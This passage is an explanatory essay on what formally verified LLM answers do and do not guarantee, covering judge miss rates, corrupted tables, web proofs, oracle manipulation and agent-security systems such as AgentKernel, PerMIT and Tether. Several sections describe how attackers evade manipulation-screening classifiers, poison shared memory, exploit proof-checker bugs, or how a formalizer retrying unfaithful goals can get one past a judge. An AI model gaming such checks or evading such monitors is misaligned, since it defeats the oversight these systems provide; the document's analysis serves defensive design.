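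For an EG-VAR proof, the tool's list would leave out the lifts, which are important. They appear in the proof, not in the goal, so a search that skips proofs shouldn't reach them. A reader would also need Lean's list of axioms. The reader would find the name `ArgmaxWhere` but no definition for it.

`lean-tcb` is experimental. OathTech says it wrote the tool mainly with the help of Claude Code and that nobody has independently audited it. OathTech advises users to verify the results by hand when the stakes are high. An omission from the tool's list would be hard to notice, since readers use the tool to avoid looking at whatever it leaves out.

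### The errors that remain

Suppose EG-VAR's formalizer writes 1,000 goals and 36 of them are unfaithful, in line with the error rate among its certified answers. A judge then reviews them with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, close to GPT-5.5's figures on special functions. It accepts 3.6 of the unfaithful goals on average and about 790 of the 964 faithful ones. The share of unfaithful goals among those accepted is

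$$\frac{36 \times 0.10}{36 \times 0.10 + 964 \times 0.82} \approx 0.45\%$$

One check therefore removes about nine-tenths of the errors, at the price of 174 unnecessary abstentions.

A second judge with the same rates would cut the errors by another factor of ten if its misses were independent of the first judge's. But models tend to overlook the same things. Ren's results for EG-VAR give a hint of how much, because Claude Opus repeated two of the four formalizer errors that Claude Sonnet had made. Four cases are very few, and they concern writing goals, not judging them. Still, suppose that the second judge likewise misses half of whatever the first one missed:

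| Checks | Unfaithful goals accepted | Faithful goals accepted | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 964 | 3.6% |
| One judge | 3.6 | 790 | 0.45% |
| Two judges, independent misses | 0.36 | 648 | 0.06% |
| Two judges, half the misses shared | 1.8 | 648 | 0.28% |

For simplicity, false alarms are independent in both of the last two rows. When the judges share some of their misses, five times as many errors remain as when their misses are independent, and the second judge still rejects another 142 faithful goals. If the judges shared all their misses, the second one would remove no errors.

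Asking the same model again is likely to help even less. After three attempts, the models in Feng and colleagues' test had still missed nearly two-thirds of the defects on average. It is better to pair a model judge with a numerical test or a search for a disproof, because these fail for different reasons than the model does.

Retries can also weaken a check, because a formalizer that keeps submitting unfaithful goals may eventually get one accepted. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. The system should therefore limit and count attempts.

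None of these checks removes anything from EG-VAR's trusted computing base. A check that can only reject goals doesn't need to be added to it, since a faulty judge could cause abstentions but couldn't get a bad proof accepted. A guarantee that EG-VAR answers the user's actual question would still depend on the goal being faithful. A check changes the probability that it is, and the new probability is only as reliable as the miss rate behind it. Nobody has measured that rate on goals about tables. The 10% comes from formulas about special functions, where more than half of the errors were deliberate alterations.

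Some verdicts are more certain because they don't depend on a judge's opinion. If Lean proves that a goal's conditions contradict each other, the goal is vacuous. But if a search finds no contradiction, there may still be one.

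## Source data that are wrong before the analysis begins

A false number in the source table can make an answer wrong even if the formal goal matches the question, the lifts are right and the software has no bugs. EG-VAR's threat model excludes corrupted source data unless a particular runtime check catches it. Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on what the user wants to know about the data.

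### Origin, alteration, age and truth

Suppose a statistics office publishes a table of national populations and a user finds a copy online. The user might want to know whether the table came from the office, whether anyone has altered it since, whether it is current, and whether the figures are correct.

A *digital signature* shows who issued a file and whether it has been changed since. The office that publishes the file computes the signature from it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If even one digit in the file changes, the check fails. But the signature on a table from 2013 stays valid, so it doesn't show that the table is current.

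A matching hash shows that the user's copy is identical to the file that was hashed. This helps if the office itself published the hash. If the hash came from the same unknown website as the table, anyone who altered the table could also have replaced the hash.

To create a *trusted timestamp*, an independent service signs a file's hash together with the time. The signature proves that the file existed by then, but not that it was new, since anyone can timestamp a 2013 table today.

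A *web proof*, explained below, shows what a website returned to somebody who asked.

| | Came from the named source | Unaltered | Current | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's signature | Yes | Since signing | Only if it covers a date | No |
| Hash | Only if the source published it | Since hashing | No | No |
| Timestamp | No | Since the stamped time | No, it gives a minimum age | No |
| Web proof | Yes, if the source runs the website | Since the download | No | No |

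The last column is the same throughout because any check on the file $d$ and its accompanying signatures, hashes and proofs $\pi$ computes some function $V(d, \pi)$. The office could publish the same file with the same signature whether the figure for Egypt is right or a clerk mistyped it. Since $d$ and $\pi$ are identical in both cases, $V$ gives the same result. Telling the cases apart would require something that differs between them, such as a second count of the population.

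This is a good argument for leaving truth out of the guarantee, but it doesn't justify leaving out alteration, which a hash can detect with little computation. EG-VAR may have been meant to include such a check, because Ren describes the code in each lift's name as an MD5 hash of the source. But the runtime evidently doesn't enforce one, since the population table's lifts also worked on the altered copies. Even if it did, the codes would be too short. Their eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion values, few enough that an attacker could keep making harmless changes to the spacing in an altered table until its hash matched.

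### Proving what a website returned

Most websites don't sign their data. A secure web connection lets the user check that the right server is replying, but the user can't prove this to anyone else. Both ends of the connection hold the same keys, so the user could forge a reply that looks just like a real one.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tackle this problem for AI agents that run on somebody else's computer. VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. Each agent has a public document that lists its model, its tools and the method for verifying each. For a tool on the web, that method can be a web proof:

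1. The operator and a separate notary set up the connection to the website together. Each holds part of the secret, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The website replies as usual. Only the operator can read the reply.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which works like a sealed fingerprint.
4. The operator reveals the relevant parts and hides others, such as passwords. A verifier checks these parts against the notary's signature, and checks that the agent built its request and read the reply by the rules in its public document.

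With a web proof, EG-VAR's users could confirm that a table came from the statistics office's website without trusting the person who ran the query. The delay would be tolerable, since in tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 a direct call took 1.80 seconds and a notarised one 2.46 seconds. Notarised calls took 6.61 seconds by the 32nd message of a conversation because each message repeated the whole conversation, but fetching a table doesn't require that. Download limits could be a bigger obstacle. The public notary allowed 16 kilobytes per session and the team's own notary 64, so a long table would have to arrive in pieces.

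For public data, Grigor and colleagues prefer a relay inside a trusted execution environment. The relay added about 1–20% to the time of a call. Their demonstration trading agent, VeriTrade, gets its market prices this way.

Both methods leave gaps. Anyone who obtained the notary's signing key could forge web proofs, and a notary would offer no protection against an operator who runs it. VET also doesn't guarantee freshness. An operator can reuse an old proof, or request a price ten times and show only the most convenient reply. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or unpredictable public random numbers.

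VET also assumes that every outside service works as specified. If VeriTrade's price service published a wrong price, the agent could trade on it and still attach a valid proof. Ren recognises this weakness in a related system from the same group, listing its remaining risk as "Wrong-but-attested". In the same column, Ren lists "Honest abstention" for EG-VAR, but EG-VAR also gave a wrong but attested answer about Egypt and Yemen instead of abstaining.

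### The altered-table tests

The Egypt question came from a larger set of tests. Ren changed one or two cells in each of several tables to contradict common knowledge, then asked questions whose answers depended on the changed cells. In the "extreme" panel, the altered tables listed Italy's GDP as $50 and showed the New England Patriots losing all 16 games. In the "subtle" panel, they listed Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634.

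Each panel covered five subjects, with two pairs of things to compare in each. Two questions about each pair, one asking which was larger and one asking for the direction of the difference, made 20 questions. These are the numbers of answers that followed the altered table:

| Set-up | Sonnet, extreme | Sonnet, subtle | Haiku, extreme | Haiku, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
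| All tools | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Restricted tools | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every other answer matched the original figures.

EG-VAR's perfect record is expected from its design, since the kernel rejects a proof whose answer doesn't fit the tool's result. For the direction questions, the kernel did not check the last step, in which an ordinary program converted the certified result into the final answer. EG-VAR's advantage over plain tools disappeared with Haiku, the weaker model, which followed the table every time once it had tools. Ren nevertheless calls the difference "robust to model strength".

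Sonnet's failures with tools were also concentrated. All four in the extreme panel were about national populations and came from two pairs of countries, each asked about in two ways. The two in the subtle panel were on comparisons of Egypt with Yemen and of Madrid's GDP with Berlin's.

Before the runs, Ren wrote down a prediction that Sonnet with the restricted tools would override the table in at least 30% of "which is larger" trials in at least three of the five subjects. In the extreme panel, this happened in only one subject. Ren reports that failure and designed the subtle panel in response, but there it happened in two subjects, still too few. The paper switches to the runs without tools to count the prediction as fulfilled.

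In those runs, Sonnet overrode 10 of the subtle changes but only 4 of the extreme ones when given only the table. Ren suggests that the model treats an outrageous figure as part of an alternate scenario and accepts it. That may be right, but the two panels covered mostly different subjects, which could also explain the difference.

### When following the table gives the wrong answer

These scores measure how often answers followed the table. Each answer that followed an altered table contradicted the original figures, so a user who wants to know about the world would reverse the scores. EG-VAR would then get 0 out of 40, Sonnet with tools would get 6, and Haiku without tools would get the highest score, 17.

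The same fidelity to the source that earned EG-VAR its perfect score therefore also carries a corrupted value, such as a population of 12 for Egypt, into a verified answer. The companion paper, *EG-VAR*, doesn't count this as a failure, because it addresses verified answers that disagree "with the intended source reading", and this answer agrees with that reading.

It doesn't follow that models should trust their memories instead. The tests guaranteed that the original figures were the right ones. In ordinary use, either the table or the model's memory could be wrong. Let $e$ be the chance that a table entry is wrong and $m$ the chance that the model misremembers the fact. If the errors are independent and exactly one of the two is wrong, the chance that it is the table is

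$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + m(1-e)}$$

Suppose one entry in a thousand in a source table is wrong, and a model checks the entries against its memory. For an obscure figure that the model misremembers 10% of the time, the table is wrong in only about 0.9% of the cases where the two disagree. That share rises to about 91% for a famous fact that the model misremembers once in 10,000 times.

A conflict with a well-known fact is therefore useful evidence, but EG-VAR discards it. I think EG-VAR should keep certifying what the table implies, but also ask a model the same question without the table and warn the user if the answers differ. This model could stay outside the trusted computing base, like a judge that checks formal goals.

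### Benchmark errors and the identity-cell validator

Ren also encountered faults that nobody had planted. When a model wrote the formal goals, 2 of the 120 answers disagreed with the reference because of errors that Ren attributes to the benchmark. The paper names two kinds, leftover HTML code in a source table and wrong arithmetic in a reference answer, but does not describe the cases. The definition of this error category refers to an appendix on failures, which refers to the caption of the results table, which refers back to the definitions.

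Of the two cases, only the leftover HTML is a fault in the source data. Ren writes that EG-VAR exposes such faults, but exposing them took a reference answer, which ordinary users don't have. In the earlier benchmark, EG-VAR matched all 120 reference answers to the same questions. If the reference answers were the same in both tests, EG-VAR must have certified the two faulty ones the first time.

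The threat model mentions one defence against corrupted data, the runtime's "identity-cell validator", which appears once in the paper without explanation. When EG-VAR looks up a cell, the runtime records the row, the value and the cell that identifies the row. The validator may therefore check that the row found for Egypt has "egypt" in its name column. Such a check would catch a damaged name or a lookup that landed on the wrong row, but not a false population in the right row. The altered-table tests fit this reading, since EG-VAR certified the altered result every time and the validator, if it was running, did not prevent it.

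### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Accountants dealt with false records long before computers existed. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, published in 1987 by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned their methods into a model of computer security. Businesses worried more about fraud and error than about secrecy, the main concern of military systems.

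In the Clark-Wilson model, only approved programs, called *transformation procedures*, may change important data such as a stock ledger. Somebody must certify that each procedure keeps valid data valid. A procedure that takes in unchecked data, such as a figure typed by a clerk, must either convert them into valid data or reject them. *Integrity verification procedures* check whether the data are valid at the time of the check.

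Let $s_0$ be the data at the start, $s_n$ the data after $n$ approved changes, and $V(s)$ the claim that $s$ is valid. The model then relies on a proof by induction:

$$V(s_0) \ \land\ \big(V(s) \Rightarrow V(T(s)) \text{ for every approved } T \text{ and every } s\big) \ \Rightarrow\ V(s_n)$$

The certified procedures justify the condition in brackets, and an integrity verification procedure justifies $V(s_0)$. EG-VAR's tools and lifts are rough counterparts of the certified procedures. But apart from the unexplained validator, EG-VAR has nothing to establish that the table was valid to begin with.

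A program can check whether records agree with one another. If a warehouse received 100 boxes and shipped 40, the ledger should show 60. If a thief then takes ten, the ledger still balances and no program has made a mistake, but only 50 boxes are left. *Commercial Security*, a summary of these ideas, notes that staff can count the actual stock and money and compare them with the computer's figures. Someone has to repeat the count from time to time, because records can stop matching the world even when no program has changed them.

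Clark and Wilson also relied on *separation of duty*. One employee orders the goods, a second records their arrival and a third approves the payment. A dishonest employee would usually need an accomplice to get the company to pay for goods that never arrived. A computer can enforce the use of three different accounts, but it can't detect whether the people using them are colluding.

The paper led to a workshop on data integrity, as Katzke and Ruthberg explain in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The organisers treated a system's agreement with the outside world as a separate subject. The report, available from NIST, has a chapter by Wilson for a working group on the "Correspondence of a System to Reality", apart from the chapter on auditing.

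### The oracle problem

Blockchains face the same difficulty, with large sums at stake. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain jointly by running the same programs and comparing the results. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold and pay out money. A smart contract can't look up a price on a website, because each computer might see a different price and their results would no longer match. An outside service called an *oracle* submits the price instead, and the computers can agree on what it submitted even if the price is wrong.

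In October 2022, a trader withdrew more than $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, after driving up a price reported by its oracle. According to a complaint by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, he first took a large position that would gain value if the platform's own token, MNGO, went up. He then bought the token rapidly on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices, and its price rose more than tenfold within an hour. His paper gains let him borrow the money against his position.

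The oracle had reported prices at which people were actually trading. Signatures from all three exchanges would have been valid, and the prices were fresh and unaltered. But the lender needed to know how much it could get for the collateral if the loan went bad, and the prices didn't show that.

Adding more computers doesn't catch wrong data if they all get it from the same source. In a sample agent document from Grigor and colleagues, a committee of seven computers has to agree on a price, but the document lists only one web address for it. Their agreement is good evidence of what that website returned, but it doesn't show that the website's price was right.

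### Checks against other evidence

Ren proposes consulting several sources and lowering a claim's grade from Verified to Supported when the sources conflict. Nobody has tested this design in EG-VAR. The kernel wouldn't enforce it, because the `downcast` axiom allows a grade to be lowered but never requires it. A solver that consulted only one source would still have Verified evidence, so the runtime would have to query all the sources itself.

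A second source, like a second proof checker, helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Two websites that copied the same spreadsheet will both contain its errors, so the system would detect no conflict between them.

With more sources, the system could use the median. If two of five sources are wrong, the median still lies within the range of the three accurate ones, however far off the other two are. This works only while most sources are accurate, and at Mango Markets one buyer moved all three prices.

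Unaltered sources also disagree, for example because their counts come from different years. The system would need some tolerance to avoid downgrading nearly everything. But a tolerance of 10% would let the altered height of Mont Blanc through, because 4,500 metres is only about 6% below the real height.

Range checks don't need a second source, but they catch only implausible values. A rule that every country must have at least 1,000 people would catch Egypt's population of 12. But the table includes dependent territories, so it could well list the Pitcairn Islands, and the rule would reject their correct population of about 50. No sensible range would exclude the Patriots' 0–16 season, because the Detroit Lions and the Cleveland Browns have both gone 0–16. Ren didn't test range checks on the altered tables. I expect they would catch many of the extreme changes and few of the subtle ones.

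Comparing columns looks more promising. The population table also gives each country's yearly growth, both as a number of people and as a percentage. Dividing the number of people added by the population should give roughly that percentage. Egypt was growing by more than a million people a year, which is inconsistent with a population of 12 and a growth rate of a few percent. If the growth figures are precise enough, the same test would catch a change of 10%. It assumes that whatever corrupted the population figure didn't change the other columns. It would miss a mistake in the original census, because the office would have calculated the growth figures from the same wrong count. This check hasn't been tested on the altered tables either.

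The most informative check is to compare the table with records that someone else made from separate observations. It also takes the most work, though EG-VAR's proofs reduce that work by listing the observations behind each answer. An auditor checking the answer about Egypt and Yemen would need to look up only two populations. The answer to "Which crater is the largest?" is harder to check, because the largest crater could be in any row, with its diameter understated.

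An auditor could instead check a random sample of cells. If 1% of the cells in a very large table are wrong, 300 checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if somebody has altered a single cell in a table of 1,000, 300 checks will find it only 30% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread careless errors than a targeted change.

The record used for comparison also has to be independent. A second database loaded from the same table will match that table perfectly, and if the clerk who keeps the ledger also counts the stock, the two figures may agree whether or not the boxes are there.

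## Stating and testing the limits of the guarantee

EG-VAR's guarantee doesn't cover the meaning of the question, the correctness of the lifts or the accuracy of the table. Other systems that combine a language model with proofs or strict checks also have to leave some things out of their guarantees, and comparing these exclusions shows which are common and which depend on the design.

### Six systems compared

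Two of the six systems are Koomullil's. One, the patent pipeline described earlier, certifies calculations on scores that measure how well a product matches a patent claim. The other, from *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), extends the method to other tasks, such as checking an answer against retrieved documents.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 real issues in Python projects, each with a known fix, and gives each issue a formal specification and a verified version of the fix. Its central claim is that if new code verifies against the specification, an equivalent Python patch will pass the project's hidden tests.

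The other three systems protect AI agents from attack, so their guarantees concern what an agent does rather than what it answers. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a layer of software between an agent and its models, tools and memory. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps text from web pages and tools out of sensitive actions until somebody has confirmed it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's commands in a sandbox, infers what the command did, and lets its effects through only if a policy allows them.

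| System | Must be correct | May misbehave | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent analysis, Koomullil | Lean's kernel and three standard axioms | Programs that write the certificates | Accuracy of the match scores |
| Pipeline certificates, Koomullil | Lean's kernel, the axiom audit and the declared assumptions, five of them about models, people or samples | The language model | Truth about the world; repeated errors that agree with a corrupted document collection |
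| SWE-PROOF, Ma and colleagues | Axioms about existing code; the match between the verified code and the Python patch | Models that write code and proofs | Whether the specification matches the intent |
| AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues | The agent registry, the Agent Kernel, three adapters, the operating system's enforcement hooks, cryptography | Outside content and tools | Physical and side-channel attacks, a compromised operating system, poor decisions that break no rule |
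| PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues | The software around the memory, its displays, the decision to confirm | Web pages, files, tool output and the language models that use the memory | Truth of confirmed content, unsafe combinations of approved values, timing |
| Tether, Sistla and colleagues | The operating system's kernel, command tracing, the file overlay, the network proxy, the inference of actions, Lean and its compiler | The agent and its commands | Kernel exploits, sandbox escapes, harmful edits to permitted files |

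The lists in the second column are a poor basis for ranking the systems, because a short list can omit things that must be trusted. Sistla and colleagues include the operating system and the compiler, while Ma and colleagues name only two "trust points", although their claim also depends on the verification software being correct.

Whether an item belongs in the second column or the last also depends on the property. The accuracy of the scores is an exclusion if a patent certificate is supposed to establish only that a calculation is right, but the scores must also be correct if a lawyer uses the certificate to decide whether a product infringes. Anyone estimating the chance of a wrong answer has to count both columns.

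### Patent scores as inputs

EG-VAR's tools copy or compute values from a table, and anyone with the table can repeat the work. A patent match score has no such table behind it because it is a machine-learning program's estimate.

Suppose a claim has three equally important elements, and the program scores a product at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on them. If coverage is the average of these scores, Lean can certify that it is 80%. If the product actually lacks the third element, that score should have been 0 and the coverage about 57%. The legal consequence is larger than the change in the number, because a product that lacks any element of a claim does not literally infringe it.

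Koomullil compares the method to a verified calculator, which does the arithmetic correctly but can't check the figures someone types in. The comparison is fair, but a certificate that reports coverage to a decimal place can easily make the scores look more reliable than they are. The case study can't show how reliable the scores are, because its patent claim is synthetic and no court has ruled on it.

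The later paper makes such dependencies easier to see because its certificates depend on named assumptions that appear in Lean's list of axioms. One assumption concerns the program that splits an answer into separate claims, and another concerns the program that checks whether a document supports or contradicts each claim. Naming these assumptions lets an auditor find and question them, but doesn't make them more likely to be true.

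### SWE-PROOF's two trust points

Ma and colleagues state plainly that their claim "is not a proof", because two of the links in it rest on tests and audits.

The first link is between the axioms and the existing code. One of the 500 issues concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a plot because it computed the chart's edges from a simplified set of points. The corrected code calls an existing function that returns the points. The team wrote an axiom stating that, in one mode, this function returns every point in order, and did not verify the function itself. If the axiom were false, the proof would describe a program that behaves differently from the real one. To test such axioms, the team runs the real function on random and specially chosen inputs and asks AI auditors to look for other inputs that violate the axiom. They reject the axiom if they find a single violation.

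The second link connects the verified code, which may be in Lean, to the Python patch that people would use. For the benchmark fixes, the team runs a Python version of the verified code alongside the real patched function on at least 100,000 inputs. When the verified code is in Lean, an AI agent has to write that Python version, and Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link.

If 100,000 independent tests find no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 3 in 100,000. This bound applies only to inputs like those the generator produces, while a proof would cover all inputs.

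The completeness of the specification is arguably a third trust point. If the specification leaves part of the required behaviour unconstrained, wrong code can verify against it and the patch can then fail the hidden tests, which would make the central claim false. The team checks for this by trying to make incorrect programs verify, but doesn't list completeness among its two trust points.

### AgentKernel's classifiers

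AgentKernel uses language models for some of its security decisions. One model screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent, and another judges whether a doubtful action fits the user's goal. Zou and colleagues don't name either model in their trusted computing base, but they include the "Agent Kernel", which contains both. Both models therefore appear to be trusted parts.

How much a classifier's mistake matters depends on the property. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel prepares a list of the files and network addresses that the tool may use, and the operating system blocks everything else, even if the classifier has made a mistake. But if the classifier approves an action that the user would have refused, the operating system will correctly enforce a list that allows too much.

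A classifier needs to be trusted if its approval settles a doubtful case, but not if it can only add refusals, for the same reason that a judge of EG-VAR's formal goals doesn't. Zou and colleagues limit the risk by using fixed rules for most decisions and calling the screening model only when the rules aren't enough. They admit that an attacker who understands the screening model can write text that it will miss. They haven't yet verified their security properties mechanically, so the guarantee rests on an argument about the design.

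PerMIT can also rely on a language model, instead of a person, to decide whether to confirm a piece of text. Jiang and colleagues prove in Lean that, in a single-user model of the system, unconfirmed text from outside can't become an argument of a sensitive action. The proof explicitly assumes that every confirmation is sound, and Jiang and colleagues say that it establishes nothing about an AI confirmer's accuracy. The proof also doesn't show that the deployed software matches the Lean model.

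### Adding up the risks

The first section bounded the chance that an accepted answer lacks the promised property. Adding the exclusions to the same calculation bounds the chance that the answer is wrong.

Let $A$ mean that the system accepts an answer, $W$ that the answer is wrong, and $F_i$ that part $i$ has failed, where the parts include both the trusted components and the excluded conditions. If the list is complete, every wrong accepted answer involves at least one failure, so

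$$P(W \mid A) \;\le\; P(F_1 \mid A) + P(F_2 \mid A) + \dots + P(F_n \mid A)$$

This is the *union bound*, which holds whether or not the failures are independent. When two parts fail on the same question, the sum counts that question twice, which can only make the bound too high.

In the table below, the 3.6% for the formal goal is the error rate among EG-VAR's certified answers when Sonnet wrote the goals. The 0.45% is the earlier estimate of the error rate that would remain after a model reviewed those goals. All the other numbers are invented.

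| Part | Ordinary use | With a judge of the goals | Attacker writes the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and axiom audit | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Runtime and tools | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Lifts | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Formal goal | 3.6% | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| Source data | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Upper bound** | **5.2%** | **2.05%** | **35.1%** |

In ordinary use, the formal goal accounts for more than two-thirds of the bound. Once a judge reviews the goals, the lifts become the largest term, so they should be improved next.

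The chance that at least one part fails is 5.1% if the failures are independent. It could be as low as 3.6% if the other parts failed only on questions that also had a bad goal. The chance of a wrong answer may be lower still, since a faulty part doesn't always make the answer wrong. For example, a wrong diameter for a small crater rarely changes which crater is the largest.

Uncertainty about the largest term, the formal goal, matters more than any of these refinements. Its 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 8.9%, which puts the total between 2.6% and 10.5%. The estimate for that term rests on only four errors in 112 answers, so quoting the 5.2% total without its range would make it look much more precise than it is.

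The calculation also treats anything missing from the list as if it never failed. The table has no row for a question based on a mistake, such as the one written as if tank destroyers were medals. It needs one only if a correct answer to such a question counts as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of sum for PerMIT's shared memory. A poisoned entry can become available to everyone if enough users endorse it without a valid objection, or if a panel clears it after someone objects. Adding the bounds for these two cases gives an upper bound on the total risk. This upper bound depends on assumptions about how many false identities an attacker controls and how often honest reviewers catch poisoned entries.

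### Why averages mislead when someone is attacking

Suppose a table reader fails only on numbers with a rare kind of punctuation, and such numbers decide the answer to one question in a thousand for ordinary users. Those users will rarely get a wrong answer, but someone who knows about the fault and can choose the table can cause one every time.

If $D(x)$ is the share of ordinary questions that are of type $x$, and $q(x)$ is the failure rate on that type, then

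$$\text{average rate} = \sum_x D(x)\,q(x), \qquad \text{attacker's rate} = \max_x q(x)$$

where the maximum covers the inputs that the attacker can supply. A benchmark estimates the first quantity and may give no information about the second.

The last column of the table therefore uses a different kind of probability. The kernel's 20% is the chance that its current version has an exploitable bug. This is the same invented figure used in the comparison of one and two proof checkers. If the kernel has such a bug, the attacker can use it on every question, and otherwise on none. The kernel is a negligible risk in ordinary use but the largest risk when an attacker writes the proofs.

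The attacker's access determines which rows change. An attacker who can edit the source table doesn't need a kernel bug, and the chance of failure for the row covering the source table could alone approach 100%. The bound would then still be true, but it would exceed 100% and so be useless.

Proofs are most valuable in this setting because they can cover every input. PerMIT's main theorems hold whatever the agent does and whatever text the attacker writes, if their assumptions are true. The attacker's best remaining option is to get harmful text confirmed. A miss rate measured on ordinary text would again be too low, because the attacker can choose the wording most likely to fool the confirmer.

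### Planting faults

A threat model predicts which faults the system will reject and which it will accept, so a tester can plant each fault and compare the result with the prediction.

Ma and colleagues use this method on their specifications. The original buggy code must fail verification, and so must most of the variants that a program makes by changing one operator in the corrected code. AI auditors also write correct and incorrect versions of each function and label each version with the verdict it should get. If the verifier's result differs from the label, the team treats the specification as faulty.

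For a system that analyses tables, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a question that the system already answers correctly.
2. Change one component and leave the rest alone.
3. Write down the expected verdict before running the system.
4. Record the actual verdict, the answer, and the check that stopped it, if any.
5. Undo the change and confirm that the correct answer returns.

These are short tests for the question about the largest crater. The correct answer is Cleopatra, which is 78 km in diameter.

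| Part | Planted fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Write "tycho" in the answer slot | Kernel rejects it |
| Proof | Submit `sorry` | Axiom audit rejects it |
| Limits on the solver | Declare a false observation inside the proof | Runtime rejects it |
| Search tool | Skip Cleopatra's row | System certifies a smaller crater |
| Runtime | Pair the diameter with the next row's name | System certifies the wrong crater |
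| Lift | Take the name from the column of discoverers | System certifies an astronomer |
| Formal goal | Ask for the smallest diameter | System certifies the smallest crater |
| Source data | Change 78 to 7 | System certifies another crater |
| Kernel | Use a version with a known bug and a proof that exploits it | System certifies a false answer |

Six of the nine tests are expected to produce a wrong answer marked as verified. Those results would confirm that the threat model describes the system correctly and show users what its exclusions mean in practice. Ren's altered tables already provide the result for the source data row, and it matches the prediction.

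The unexpected results are the most useful. If the system certifies an answer whose proof is `sorry`, the audit isn't working or runs too late. If the system rejects the altered diameter, it has a check that its documentation doesn't describe. The expected results should change as the system improves. For example, if the kernel computed the largest crater from the whole table, it should reject the result of a tool that skips a row.

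The tests also need harmless changes, because a system that rejected everything would pass the first three rows. For example, reordering the craters shouldn't change the answer. In Koomullil's experiment, a check that looks for contradictions between an answer and its sources caught every planted contradiction but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound cases. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of sound cases to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses after earlier versions of this experiment, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence.

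Another of Koomullil's experiments planted unsafe actions for an agent working with files. The checks in Lean blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. Lean applied the rules correctly, but the rules didn't describe every unsafe action. The log of missed attacks showed which rules needed extending.

Planted faults give limited evidence about error rates. A component that catches all 30 planted faults could still miss almost 10% of real faults, even if the 30 were a random sample of real faults. Planted faults usually aren't a random sample, because testers plant the ones they can think of. Testing one fault at a time also misses attacks that need two faults, like the Collatz file that exploited different bugs in two proof checkers.

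### Wording the guarantee

The label "Verified" leaves users to guess what somebody verified. "Follows from this table" would be more accurate for EG-VAR, and a short statement could give the rest:

> **This answer follows from the table, under the rules listed below.** A language model translated your question as "Which row has the largest value in the column 'diameter (km)', and what name does that row give?", which may not match what you meant. In our last test, 4 of 112 certified answers were wrong because of a bad translation. We chose clear questions for that test, so the risk for yours may be higher. We used the copy of the table identified here, downloaded on the date shown, and have not checked whether it is true, complete or up to date. An error in our rules for reading the table, the programs that searched it and recorded the results, or the proof checker could also make the answer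 wrong. If the system cannot find a proof, it gives no answer, which does not mean the answer is "no".

The order of the warnings matters because users are unlikely to read a long list. The translation comes first because it was the largest term in the calculation for ordinary use. A system that reads data from unknown websites should probably list the data first.

Showing the translated question also lets the user catch some mistakes. EG-VAR's question about the top five oil companies would have appeared without the words "top five". The English version must be generated from the formal goal itself, preferably with fixed templates, because a language model given the original question might put the missing words back.

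The statement gives the error rate for one cause, not the total error rate. An operator could publish a total only after comparing certified answers to questions like the user's with reliable reference answers and measuring how often they were wrong. Adding guesses for the other causes would produce a number that could be mistaken for a measurement.

Koomullil proposes a more detailed "Universal Assurance Card" for each answer. The card gives one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue (what remains of an answer after the system removes claims it can't certify) or abstain. It also describes the evidence, its freshness and the scope of the result. Each organisation could set its own rules for which cards to accept. The card exists as a specification, and the two published examples use illustrative values, so nobody yet knows whether it would help people make better decisions.

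### Are such guarantees worth having?

Researchers disagree about how much a conditional guarantee is worth, especially when the aim is to control what powerful AI systems do in the physical world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is relative to the world model and the specification. In EG-VAR, the lifts and the table act as a very small world model, the formal goal is the specification, and Lean's kernel is the verifier.

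Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that this leaves the hardest work undone. A proof is about symbols, and turning it into a strong guarantee about the physical world would require an accurate model of the relevant physics or biology and good measurements of the starting conditions. For example, a computer might take only a few seconds to check a proof that a new molecule is harmless to people, but nobody has a model of the human body good enough to make the proof worth trusting.

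Proponents reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof can then cover all of them. An engineer can show that a bridge will survive any wind below a stated limit without knowing tomorrow's wind speed. The designers can also start with narrow uses, monitor the system while it runs, and switch to a simple backup if events fall outside the model. A written model also gives critics definite assumptions to challenge, whereas a long series of successful tests may leave them hidden.

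A critic can answer that the range has to include whatever eventually goes wrong. The designers of the radar at Thule could have allowed for any number of aircraft and still left out the moon. If designers widen the model to allow for almost anything, the proof may rule out every useful action. The backup has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice, before the damage is done, that the model no longer covers what is happening.

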